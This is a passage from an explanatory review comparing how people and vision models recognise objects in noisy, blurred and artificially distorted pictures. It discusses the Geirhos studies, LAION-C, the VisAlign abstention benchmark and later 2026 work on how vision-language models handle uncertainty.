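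Models did better on prediction consistency, which is how often the answer stays the same after the image is changed. The best three matched or beat people at every level of Gaussian noise. But no participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human figure must compare one person's answer to the original with another person's answer to the altered version. Ordinary disagreement between people lowers the human figure, while each model is compared only with itself. That probably explains why every model beat people on consistency when the change was tiny.

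A noisy picture and a blurred one with the same visual change (Δv) can differ in difficulty for people. Human accuracy fell along similar curves for four kinds of noise, and along similar curves for five kinds of blur, but it began to fall steeply at a different Δv for noise than for blur. Xu and colleagues' score removes this mismatch. Networks also responded differently to noises that people found equally hard. They did better with heavy uniform noise than with heavy Gaussian noise.

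The visual-change scale can grade individual pictures, but only for changes to pixels such as noise and blur, not for rotation or a new viewpoint. The human-difficulty scale can be used for any alteration, but it requires testing people on each new condition. Researchers could combine the two by using Δv to choose closely spaced severities of blur or noise and then measuring human accuracy at each one, which would add data to the far regime, where it is sparse.

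The area under a Δv curve also includes pictures that people can no longer recognise, which Xu and colleagues exclude. A model that still names the objects in those pictures correctly gains accuracy that can make up for errors on pictures people find easy. The method allows other weightings, such as more weight on heavy snow for a vehicle in the Arctic, so a researcher could also stop the curve where human accuracy reaches chance.

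## Have models caught up with people, and do they fail on the same images?

In 2018, people recognised objects in degraded pictures better than the leading networks did. By 2025, the best models did better than people, at least in tests that limited how long people could look. Models' errors have become more like people's on some kinds of altered picture, but on most kinds they have not, even though the models are more accurate.

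### Twelve degradations and three networks

For their 2018 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers to pictures degraded in twelve ways. They tested three CNNs trained on ImageNet: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the one on greyscale pictures, which had three.

| People's lead over the networks | Degradations |
|---|---|
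| Little or none | Greyscale, false colours |
| Small | Low contrast, phase noise, power equalisation |
| Large | Uniform noise, blur, high-pass filter, rotation, three kinds of eidolon |

A picture can be described as a sum of light and dark waves, and phase noise and power equalisation both change those waves. Phase noise shifts them out of place, while power equalisation makes the waves at each scale the same strength in every picture.

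On hard pictures, people still used all 16 categories about equally, while each network increasingly favoured a few. The researchers measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in category c. H is 4 bits for an observer who uses all 16 categories equally and 0 for one who always gives the same answer. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise but favoured "dog" and "bird" under phase noise. The researchers could spread a network's answers more evenly across the categories by drawing them at random from its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable category, but this greatly reduced its accuracy.

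### Training on the noise in the test

To test whether the networks did worse only because they had not been trained on these degradations, the researchers trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of picture. Each copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on.

Their skill did not carry over to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, although the researchers checked this only informally. A network trained on either type of noise did little better than guessing on the other.

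Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Two more networks, trained on every distortion but one, did well on those eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise that was left out. Guessing would score about 6%, while a network trained on that noise scored more than 70%.

The specialists outperformed people, but the comparison favoured them. They had trained on huge numbers of pictures with the same distortion, while people had probably never seen some of these distortions before. People still recognised many of the objects, so good performance on unfamiliar distortions is possible. The networks had also trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet, so the experiment did not test the effect of much larger training sets.

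A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, expected machine-learning researchers to produce algorithms that did far better "in short order". The forecast came true for accuracy within three years.

### Higher accuracy, different errors

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in total. It used 17 kinds of altered picture: the 12 earlier degradations, plus sketches, restyled pictures, edge drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The models included standard CNNs, ViTs and CLIP, and their training sets ranged from about one million pictures to almost a billion.

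The table shows six of them. Raw agreement is the share of pictures that a model and a person both got right or both got wrong. Error consistency (EC) corrects this share for agreement expected by chance. The averages leave out the easiest condition in each series and conditions in which people scored below 20%.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy (%) | Raw agreement with people (%) | EC with people |
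|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 76.4 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 74.4 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 75.8 | 0.28 |
| SWSL | 940 million | 69.8 | 75.2 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 66.5 | 0.21 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 59.7 | 0.17 |

Noisy Student and SWSL are CNNs trained on very large image collections. Noisy Student was much more accurate than people, and ViT-L was slightly more accurate. But people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so Noisy Student and ViT-L outperformed only fast human recognition.

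Noisy Student also had the highest raw agreement with people, but its error consistency (EC) was about the same as that of AlexNet, which classified barely half as many pictures correctly. Noisy Student's extra accuracy raised its raw agreement but did not make it more likely to fail on the same pictures as people.

Noisy Student's higher average accuracy doesn't by itself force its EC as low as 0.17. If people were right on 72% of the pictures, which is close to their real average, an observer with Noisy Student's accuracy could still reach an EC of about 0.69. The maximum possible EC would be lower in conditions where the two accuracies were further apart.

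### Two patterns in the 2021 data

The 17 kinds of picture fell into two groups. One group contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting cues. People were more accurate than the models on these pictures, and the more accurate a model was on them, the more closely its errors matched people's. Models trained on large collections were more accurate and made errors more like people's.

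The other twelve kinds included low contrast, uniform noise, rotation and eidolons. On these pictures the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of better models were no more human-like.

Part of this contrast may come from the formula for EC. Suppose people are right on 80% of the pictures. As a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the highest EC it can reach rises from 0.29 to 0.74. At 95% accuracy, the limit falls to 0.35. The limit therefore rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls as the model moves beyond it. Geirhos and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real change in how the models recognise objects.

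The models with the most human-like errors appeared in the tests on sketches. Most networks made errors very similar to each other's, whatever their design. ResNet-50 had an error consistency (EC) of 0.74 with VGG-16, another CNN, and 0.67 with a small ViT. A few models trained on large collections, including CLIP and SWSL, made errors much closer to people's, and some of these agreed more with people than with standard networks. The researchers report that these were the first models to do so.

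Averaged over all 17 kinds of picture, people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, and this result held in the statistical re-analysis by Klein and colleagues. In 2026, Xu and colleagues similarly found that one person's errors predict another person's answers better than they predict any model's. But they used the same human answers, so this does not confirm the finding with new participants.

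### When the test is already in the training data

Models trained on web pictures do better on noisy and blurred pictures than older models did, but it is hard to tell why. They may be better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of pictures, or their training data may already have included noisy and blurred ones.

Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem for CLIP in 2021. They thought its training data probably included greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few if any eidolons or pictures with conflicting cues. The best models nevertheless beat people on eidolons, so exposure to the test distortions may not explain all of the progress.

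Li and colleagues searched LAION, the collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. Their distance measurements, described earlier, also showed that ImageNet-C is closer to LAION than their own test, LAION-C, is.

Their third piece of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to the models is weaker. The same models did much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, even when both tests used the same 16 categories, but LAION-C could be harder simply because it removes more information from the images.

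The search shows that such pictures exist in LAION, but not how common they are or how much they help. Measuring how much they help would require training the same model twice, once on all of LAION and once without its noisy and blurred pictures, and comparing the scores on ImageNet-C.

### Six invented distortions

Li and colleagues wanted distortions so artificial that they would be rare even on the web. They settled on six, each with five severities:

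| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a different picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts areas sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines | 4 to 20 shifted areas |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, coloured line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
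| Stickers | Scatters small pieces of other photographs over it | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a 14 by 14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |

Even the mildest level of Stickers hides about 66% of the object, and the strongest hides 92%. For Geometric Shapes, the figures are 62% and 93%. The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized ViT could do no better than chance.

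The researchers chose 273 photographs for each of 16 categories and applied every distortion at every severity, which made 131,040 pictures. The categories differ from those in the earlier studies and include fish, fruit, snakes and musical instruments. They removed photographs that showed objects from two categories, such as a dog with a ball.

Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened room. The researchers excluded one other student for extreme tiredness. Each of the nineteen saw 600 pictures, half with one distortion and half with another. They practised on different distortions so that they could not learn the test distortions beforehand. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to choose a category.

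### People and models on LAION-C

The researchers evaluated 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These two chatbots classified 48,000 of the pictures, using a prompt that listed the categories with examples of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Average |
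|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
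| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The "best person" row combines the best scorer on each distortion, out of about six people, because each participant saw only two distortions. EVA-G, a very large ViT, still beat this combination by 12 points on average.

All of that lead comes from the last three distortions. On Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, EVA-G averaged 77% and the best people only 47%. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, the best people averaged 64%, compared with 58% for EVA-G and 63% for EVA02-L. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people beat every model. With a different choice of six distortions, people might have scored higher overall.

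The two chatbots show the same split. GPT-4o was seven points more accurate overall than the average person, but less accurate on Mosaic and Glitched. Gemini was less accurate than the average person on each of the first three distortions.

Li and colleagues suggest that the EVA models cope so well with hidden objects partly because they trained by filling in covered parts of pictures. Recognising a partly hidden object would therefore not be new to them, even if stickers are rare on the web. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large BEiT-v2, which also trained on covered pictures, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

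The models also ranked differently on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.66, so about one pair of models in six swapped places. ImageNet-C is therefore a fair guide to which models do well on stranger distortions, but not a reliable way to choose between similar models.

### What fine-tuning recovered

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a CLIP-trained ViT on about 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions.

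| Pictures | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

A model that was almost perfect on clean photographs got three out of four Stickers pictures wrong. Training recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the pictures still contained a lot of information about the category. Under the strongest Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%, so the model's low score there must have come mostly from unfamiliarity. This is better evidence that LAION-C is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model than the low scores themselves.

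The exact gain for Stickers is uncertain because the paper also lists results for each severity, and their averages, 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, don't match its other figures. The two sets of results differ even more for Geometric Shapes, where accuracy before fine-tuning is 64% in one and 12% in the other. They match for the other distortions.

The experiment led to the same conclusion as in 2018, this time with a far stronger model. Training a network on one distortion can greatly raise its accuracy on that distortion, but the gain is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Li and colleagues don't recommend fine-tuning as a way to make models robust, and they suspect the fine-tuned model relied on cues people would not use.

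### Are better models less like people?

Li and colleagues argue, based on LAION-C, that better performance on such tests used to bring models closer to people but now makes them "super-human (in other words, less human-like)". They point out that models' errors match people's poorly, and that models are highly accurate on pictures in which almost the whole object is hidden.

The error consistency (EC) scores suggest only that models have not become more human-like, not that they have become less so. The paper gives the range of EC between models and people as 0 to 0.4 in the text and 0.15 to 0.45 in a caption. Either way, the researchers consider it similar to the range found for older models in 2021. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and the LAION-C scores, as described, combine all the severities.

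The models' EC also can't be compared with the EC between two people, because only one person classified each picture. If two people reached an EC of only 0.45 on these distortions, the best models would already match them.

The models' high accuracy makes EC even harder to interpret. EVA-G was right on 97.2% of the Luminance Checkerboard pictures and the average person on 53.1%. At those accuracies, EC cannot exceed about 0.06, even if people also failed on every picture that EVA-G got wrong. EVA-G's accuracy would therefore produce a low score on that distortion whatever strategy the model used.

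Performance on hidden objects is more direct evidence. If stickers cover nine-tenths of an object and a model still names it, the model is probably using information that people don't. Li and colleagues think this is often the visible background. They didn't test this by changing the backgrounds, although ImageNet-9's method would allow it.

### Is it a fault?

For a scientist who wants a model of human vision, it is clearly a fault if the model recognises objects that people can't, because a good model should fail where people fail. For most other users, whether this is a fault depends on which pictures the model and people disagree on.

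EC treats a disagreement the same way whether the model or the person is right. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-G got only 2.8% of the pictures wrong, so it was right in nearly all of its disagreements with people. Few users would want to remove those disagreements. On Glitched pictures, the average person scored 25 percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Gemini's sample of pictures was typical, people would have recognised an object that Gemini missed in at least a quarter of the pictures. A person relying on Gemini would find such mistakes hard to anticipate.

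The paper gives examples of these mistakes. Under the mildest Mosaic, Gemini labelled a fish a dog and described its head and front legs. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit a butterfly because many of the small pictures in it appeared to show butterflies. When GPT-4o failed on Stickers, it typically named what was on the stickers. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is. A chatbot's explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer.

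Correct answers can also be a concern if they depend on a shortcut, such as naming a hidden boat because the picture shows water. Li and colleagues find the high scores reassuring because the best models did well on several very different distortions, which suggests that they don't depend on any single cue. But all six distortions start from ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the background usually fits the object, so the test can't show how often a mismatched background would mislead a model.

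### What newer multimodal models have been tested on

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people and the newest multimodal models name the objects in the same altered pictures. Several comparisons from 2026 cover related tasks.

The closest paper may be *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which covers Gestalt grouping, the way vision joins separate parts into a whole, and includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its title fits Li and colleagues' reading of LAION-C, but people and models that group parts differently may still name the same objects.

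*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares how people and models describe scenes. Multimodal models made fewer errors of every kind than earlier systems, including failures to detect or recognise objects. Only one kind of error remained significant, and it suggests that these models sometimes base their descriptions on different parts of the picture than people do.

Comparisons between models and people can go out of date within weeks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and 19 models judged whether portraits were real. In June 2026, the best models were statistically level with adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored above the young adults' average. LAION-C's results for GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

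*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could identify the alteration in a picture rather than the object. Each of its 13,500 questions offered four combinations of a distortion and a severity, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. Their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, but individually they averaged 60.2%, slightly below the best model.

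Goyal and colleagues call this kind of perception a major weakness of current models, but judging by the human scores, the task seems hard for trained people too. It also tests a different skill from recognition. A person can recognise a zebra in a blurred photograph without knowing whether the blur is Gaussian or comes from a lens, and the same may be true of a model. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38% on the mildest distortions to 73% on the strongest, whereas accuracy at naming objects usually falls as distortions get stronger.

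Li and colleagues published the LAION-C pictures in 2025, so anyone could now run the newest models on them. They ask others not to train on the pictures except for analysis, but developers who collect training data from the web may pick them up by accident. A high score from a new model would then raise the same doubt as a high score on ImageNet-C.

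## What should a model do when people can no longer recognise the object?

Most of the experiments described so far made people name a category for every picture, even if they had to guess. Xu and colleagues had to leave out the conditions in which people did no better than chance. If people can answer "I can't tell", these pictures become useful again, because researchers can test whether a model also abstains on them.

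Lee and colleagues built VisAlign around this option. They argue that tests limited to changes that preserve an object's identity cover only part of human visual behaviour. People also decline to classify a truck when the list contains only animals, whereas a model could pass every identity-preserving test and still label the truck a rhinoceros. People also become less certain when a picture is dark or blurred.

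### Ten mammals and eight kinds of picture

The researchers set four requirements for a dataset of this kind. Each category must be precisely defined and familiar to ordinary people. The pictures must cover a wide range of realistic situations, and each must have a correct response that is indisputable or at least reasonable.

Precise definitions are hard to find. CIFAR-10 has separate categories for cars and trucks, but a dictionary definition of a car (an engine, four wheels and seats for a few people) also fits many trucks. Lee and colleagues therefore took their ten categories from biology and had two zoologists check them. The categories are tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human.

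The test set has 900 pictures:

| Group | What the pictures show | Number | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-Act | Ordinary photographs of the ten mammals | 100 | Name the mammal |
| Must-Act | The mammals in unlikely places | 100 | Name the mammal |
| Must-Act | The mammals with adversarial noise | 100 | Name the mammal |
| Must-Abstain | Other animals, objects and textures | 100 | Abstain |
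| Must-Abstain | Creatures that combine two animals | 100 | Abstain |
| Must-Abstain | Close relatives, such as donkeys | 100 | Abstain |
| Must-Abstain | Drawings, sculptures and the like | 100 | Abstain |
| Uncertain | Cropped or corrupted photographs of the mammals | 200 | Divide as people's answers do |

A crowd of human judges rated only the 200 Uncertain pictures, and the researchers decided the right response to the other 700 themselves. Few people would dispute that a truck is not one of the ten mammals, but the decision about drawings is more debatable. People in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues readily named objects in sketches, whereas in VisAlign "elephant" is the wrong answer for a drawing of an elephant. Lee and colleagues excluded drawings to avoid arguments about how abstract an elephant can be before it stops being one. A model can break this rule of the task and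 still recognise the drawing just as a person would.

### How 134 people answered

The researchers made the Uncertain pictures by cropping photographs or applying one of the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at intensities from 1 to 10. Online workers then chose one of the ten mammals or an eleventh option, "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". Each worker judged 35 pictures, including ten distractors that showed something else, so that workers would not assume that every dark picture contained a mammal. The researchers discarded the results of anyone who chose a mammal for a distractor.

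Each picture's label was the distribution of answers from 134 people. If 60% chose "zebra" and 40% abstained, a perfectly aligned model would assign a probability of 0.6 to "zebra" and 0.4 to abstaining.

Lee and colleagues measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Kappa was 0.91 when the same workers saw the same pictures twice and 0.80 between workers. The workers were reliable, but agreement this close also suggests that many of the Uncertain pictures were not very uncertain.

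The researchers chose a sample of 134 people to keep the error in each share below five percentage points. By the usual formula, that is enough for a share near 1 in 11, which each option would get if people chose at random. For a share of 50%, the margin is about 8.5 points, so the labels are least precise for the pictures people disagree about most. Reducing that margin to five points would take nearly 400 people.

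The eleventh option also combines three reasons for not naming a mammal: the picture shows something else, the worker can't decide, or the worker can't see what it is. Workers were told to name a mammal only if they were certain, and to abstain if they saw only part of one. Workers who abstained on a cropped tiger may therefore have recognised it and followed the instructions. Different instructions would probably have produced different shares.

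### Adding an eleventh answer

The researchers trained five kinds of network on photographs of the ten mammals: a ViT, a related transformer called Swin, two CNNs (DenseNet and ConvNeXt), and MLP-Mixer, which is neither a CNN nor a transformer. Each network gives ten probabilities that add up to one, which leaves nothing for abstention. A separate method therefore calculates a probability of abstaining, a, and the ten others shrink to make room:

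q(abstain) = a

q(zebra) = (1 − a) × p(zebra)

Lee and colleagues tried eight such methods. The simplest, which they call softmax probability, uses the entropy of the ten probabilities, so a is high when the network spreads the probability over many animals. An adjusted version rescales the network's scores and slightly alters the picture first. Two other methods average the entropy over several predictions, either from one network with random parts switched off (MC-Dropout) or from five separately trained copies (Deep Ensemble).

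The remaining four methods use the activity of the network's internal layers to measure how far the picture is from what the network has learned. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar training pictures and abstains if even those are far away. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest category, allowing for how much that category varies. TAPUDD does the same with clusters it finds in the training data, and OpenMax compares the picture with the average activity for each category.

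A network trained without pictures of trucks may still label a truck "rhinoceros" with a probability of 0.98. The entropy is then low, so the softmax method does not abstain. The nearest-neighbour method does abstain if the truck produces internal activity in the network unlike that of any training picture. But a zebra lying down may also produce unfamiliar activity, and the method may then wrongly abstain.

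### Checking the distance score

To score a picture, Lee and colleagues measure the distance between people's eleven shares, p, and the model's eleven probabilities, q. They use the Hellinger distance, which can be written as

h(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ × qᵢ))

It is 0 when the two sets of numbers are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all, so lower is better.

The researchers say that the Hellinger distance can separate models that have the same Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure. In their example there are three options and everyone chooses the first, so p is [1, 0, 0]. One model gives [0.3, 0, 0.7] and another gives [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. But the Hellinger distance is about 0.67 for both, because with this p it depends only on the probability given to the first option, which is 0.3 in each model.

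The formula printed in the paper is not the standard one. It adds up the separate differences between square roots:

(1 ÷ √2) × Σ |√pᵢ − √qᵢ|

This gives 0.91 for the first model and 1.15 for the second. The values distinguish the models, but the second is above 1, which the researchers give as the maximum. Their published results fit the standard formula. For example, the ViT scored 1.000 on foreign objects with the adjusted softmax method. The standard formula gives that score to a model that never abstains, whereas the printed formula would give at least 1.41.

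For the 700 pictures with a single right response, the standard distance therefore depends only on the probability that the model gives to that response:

h = √(1 − √q(right response))

Suppose two models are given a clear photograph of a tiger. One assigns 0.7 to "tiger" and 0.3 to abstention. The other also assigns 0.7 to "tiger" but splits the remaining 0.3 equally among zebra, elephant and giraffe. Lee and colleagues use this pair to explain why a score should use all eleven numbers, but both models score 0.40. The difference between the models could matter to a user, because declining to answer usually does less harm than naming the wrong animal.

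On these 700 pictures, the Hellinger distance ranks models' answers to any one picture in the same order as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its remaining advantage is that it stays finite when a model gives the right response zero probability. The probabilities a model gives the other ten responses affect the score only when people disagree. For example, if 60% of people answer "zebra" and 40% abstain, a model that gives "zebra" 0.6 and abstention 0.4 scores 0, while one that gives "zebra" 0.6 and "camel" 0.4 scores 0.63.

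### Naming zebras or refusing trucks

The table gives average distances for Swin with two of the abstention methods. For the last two columns, the researchers started with a network trained on ImageNet and then trained only its top layer on the ten mammals.

| Pictures | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | Softmax, after ImageNet | Nearest neighbour, after ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.106 | 0.370 | 0.149 | 0.293 |
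| Unlikely places | 0.362 | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.371 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.221 | 0.456 | 0.168 | 0.344 |
| Foreign objects | 0.793 | 0.549 | 0.212 | 0.280 |
| Combined animals | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.711 | 0.573 |
| Close relatives | 0.800 | 0.545 | 0.383 | 0.460 |
| Drawings, sculptures | 0.829 | 0.554 | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Cropped or corrupted | 0.625 | 0.543 | 0.319 | 0.374 |
| Average | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.385 |

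Without ImageNet, neither method did well on both ordinary photographs and foreign objects. We can turn the distances back into rough probabilities by assuming that every picture in a group had the average distance. With the softmax method, Swin assigned a probability of about 98% to the right mammal on ordinary photographs, but only 14% to abstaining on foreign objects. With the nearest-neighbour method, these probabilities were about 74% and 49%.

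The other four networks showed the same trade-off between these two methods. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues describe the reverse, saying that distance-based methods suit the Must-Act pictures and softmax methods suit the Must-Abstain ones. Their results contradict this, since lower distances are better.

A program that ignored the picture and always abstained would score 1 on the three Must-Act categories, 0 on the four Must-Abstain categories and at most 1 on the Uncertain pictures, for an average of no more than 0.50. Without ImageNet, all 40 combinations of network and method did worse, with averages from 0.522 to 0.727. Such a program would be useless, so a VisAlign average means little without the separate results for each category.

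Pretraining on ImageNet reduced Swin's softmax distance on foreign objects from 0.793 to 0.212. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues took some of those objects from ImageNet, so the network had probably already learned to tell trucks and guitars from mammals. Combined animals remained difficult, perhaps because half a zebra still has a zebra's stripes. The benefit also depended on the network. DenseNet's average softmax distance rose from 0.562 to 0.643, but its results varied so much between training runs that some runs may have failed.

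These experiments were small. The training set had 12,500 photographs, with a tenth set aside for validation, and the networks date from 2023 or earlier. The experiments used only ten mammals, so the results may not carry over to longer lists or to categories with vaguer boundaries, such as cups and bowls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the small number of categories and attribute it partly to the cost of collecting 134 answers per picture. They also note that artificial corruptions can't cover every kind of real uncertainty.

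### The cost of a wrong answer

A distance between probabilities doesn't show what a model would actually do. For that, Lee and colleagues devised a reliability score. The model abstains if its abstention probability is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise names its most probable mammal. Each wrong answer costs c points:

| Picture | Right mammal | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
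| Must-Act | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Must-Abstain | 0 (corrupted pictures only) | −c | +1 |

An Uncertain picture counts as Must-Act if more than half of the people named the original mammal, and as Must-Abstain otherwise. On a Must-Abstain picture, a model scores 0 for correctly naming the mammal and one point for abstaining.

The cost determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a picture certainly shows one of the ten mammals, answering pays only when the probability of being right is above

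c ÷ (1 + c)

The confidence a model needs to justify answering is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 1, 90% when it is 9 and 99.8% when it is 450. The researchers report scores for penalties of 0, 450 and 900. Over 900 pictures, a model cannot score above zero if it makes two mistakes at a penalty of 450, or one at a penalty of 900.

Every combination of network and method scored far below zero at both of the higher penalties, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that such models are not perfectly safe to use. That is true, but the standard is so strict that a careful person might fail it too, and the paper reports no human score. The number of mistakes, which we can work out from the published scores, is more informative. Without ImageNet, Swin made 502 penalised mistakes with the softmax method and 257 with the nearest-neighbour method.

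Lee and colleagues also found that models with smaller distances tended to have higher reliability scores, and they conclude that visual alignment can stand in for reliability. Some correlation was likely, because both scores use the same right responses and the same abstention probabilities. The relationship also fails in an important case. After training on ImageNet, the ViT looked better aligned with the softmax method, at an average distance of 0.322, than with the nearest-neighbour method, at 0.460. But the softmax version made 174 serious mistakes and the nearest-neighbour version only 66, so the nearest-neighbour version is the better choice when mistakes do serious harm.

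### Doubt in newer models

Lee and colleagues have put the 900 test pictures online without their labels, and developers can submit predictions to a leaderboard. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published VisAlign results for the newest multimodal models. The test requires eleven probabilities per picture, but a chatbot replies in words, so an experimenter would have to ask it to state its probabilities or ask it the same question many times.

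Other researchers have tested whether vision-language models (VLMs) can tell when a picture is too poor to judge. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small VLMs to identify an object in a red box, with four options. They set the density of the fog in metres of visibility. The share of an object's light that gets through is

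t = exp(−3.912 × z ÷ V)

where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. An object at distance V keeps 2% of its contrast.

The models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At about two metres it was at chance (25%), yet four of the five models still gave their chosen answer an average probability of 68% to 84%. The fifth was underconfident from the start. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models began to choose it slightly before their accuracy had fallen halfway to chance. When the option was "I don't know" instead, one model switched to it too late. The wording can therefore change when a model abstains, and it probably also changed when the people who labelled VisAlign abstained.

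Testing on ImageNet-C would not have revealed any of this. According to Fauzan and Surya, its five fog severities correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, at which the models lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. Their experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models abstained on the pictures that people would have found too foggy to recognise.

Letting a model answer "unknown" doesn't always help. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) offered models that option on degraded pictures and found that they still had limited ability to express doubt in proportion to the missing evidence. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni tested 16 VLMs on pairs of videos about simple physics, in which one small change made the outcome impossible to determine. The models had to answer one version and abstain on the other, and the best score was 0.292. Yet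 a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activity whether the question had an answer, so at least some of the information needed to abstain was present, but the models did not use it in their replies.

Unlike the tests above, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares models' uncertainty with people's. It tests eight CNNs on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of facial expressions. Singh and Pakrashi measured human disagreement by the entropy of people's votes and compared it with several measures of the models' uncertainty. The correlations for individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, so models tended to be more uncertain when people disagreed, but not reliably.

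Their most striking figure, that all eight networks gave the same answer on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures while people's answers were divided, needs more caution. About 51 people labelled each picture, with no option to abstain, and a single dissenting vote counted as division. If each person slipped at random on 2% of pictures, about 64% of the pictures would have at least one dissenting vote even if none were ambiguous. People were in fact divided on about 64%. Real ambiguity must account for some of the disagreement, since people often confused cats with dogs and deer with horses, but the figure can't show how much.

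Fine-tuning a model on human judgements of similarity can bring its uncertainty closer to people's. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), models trained this way were more uncertain where people took longer to respond.

### Should a model stop where people stop?

Li and colleagues found models that could name objects in pictures where most people could not. A model trained to match VisAlign's labels would abstain on such pictures. Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection that a machine should try to see more than people can, and give several reasons for preferring the human limit.

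If corruption keeps increasing, a picture eventually becomes pure noise or a black rectangle. The original label is then a meaningless target, because any answer would be based on the noise. This doesn't happen at a fixed severity, so the researchers use people's answers to decide when it has happened.

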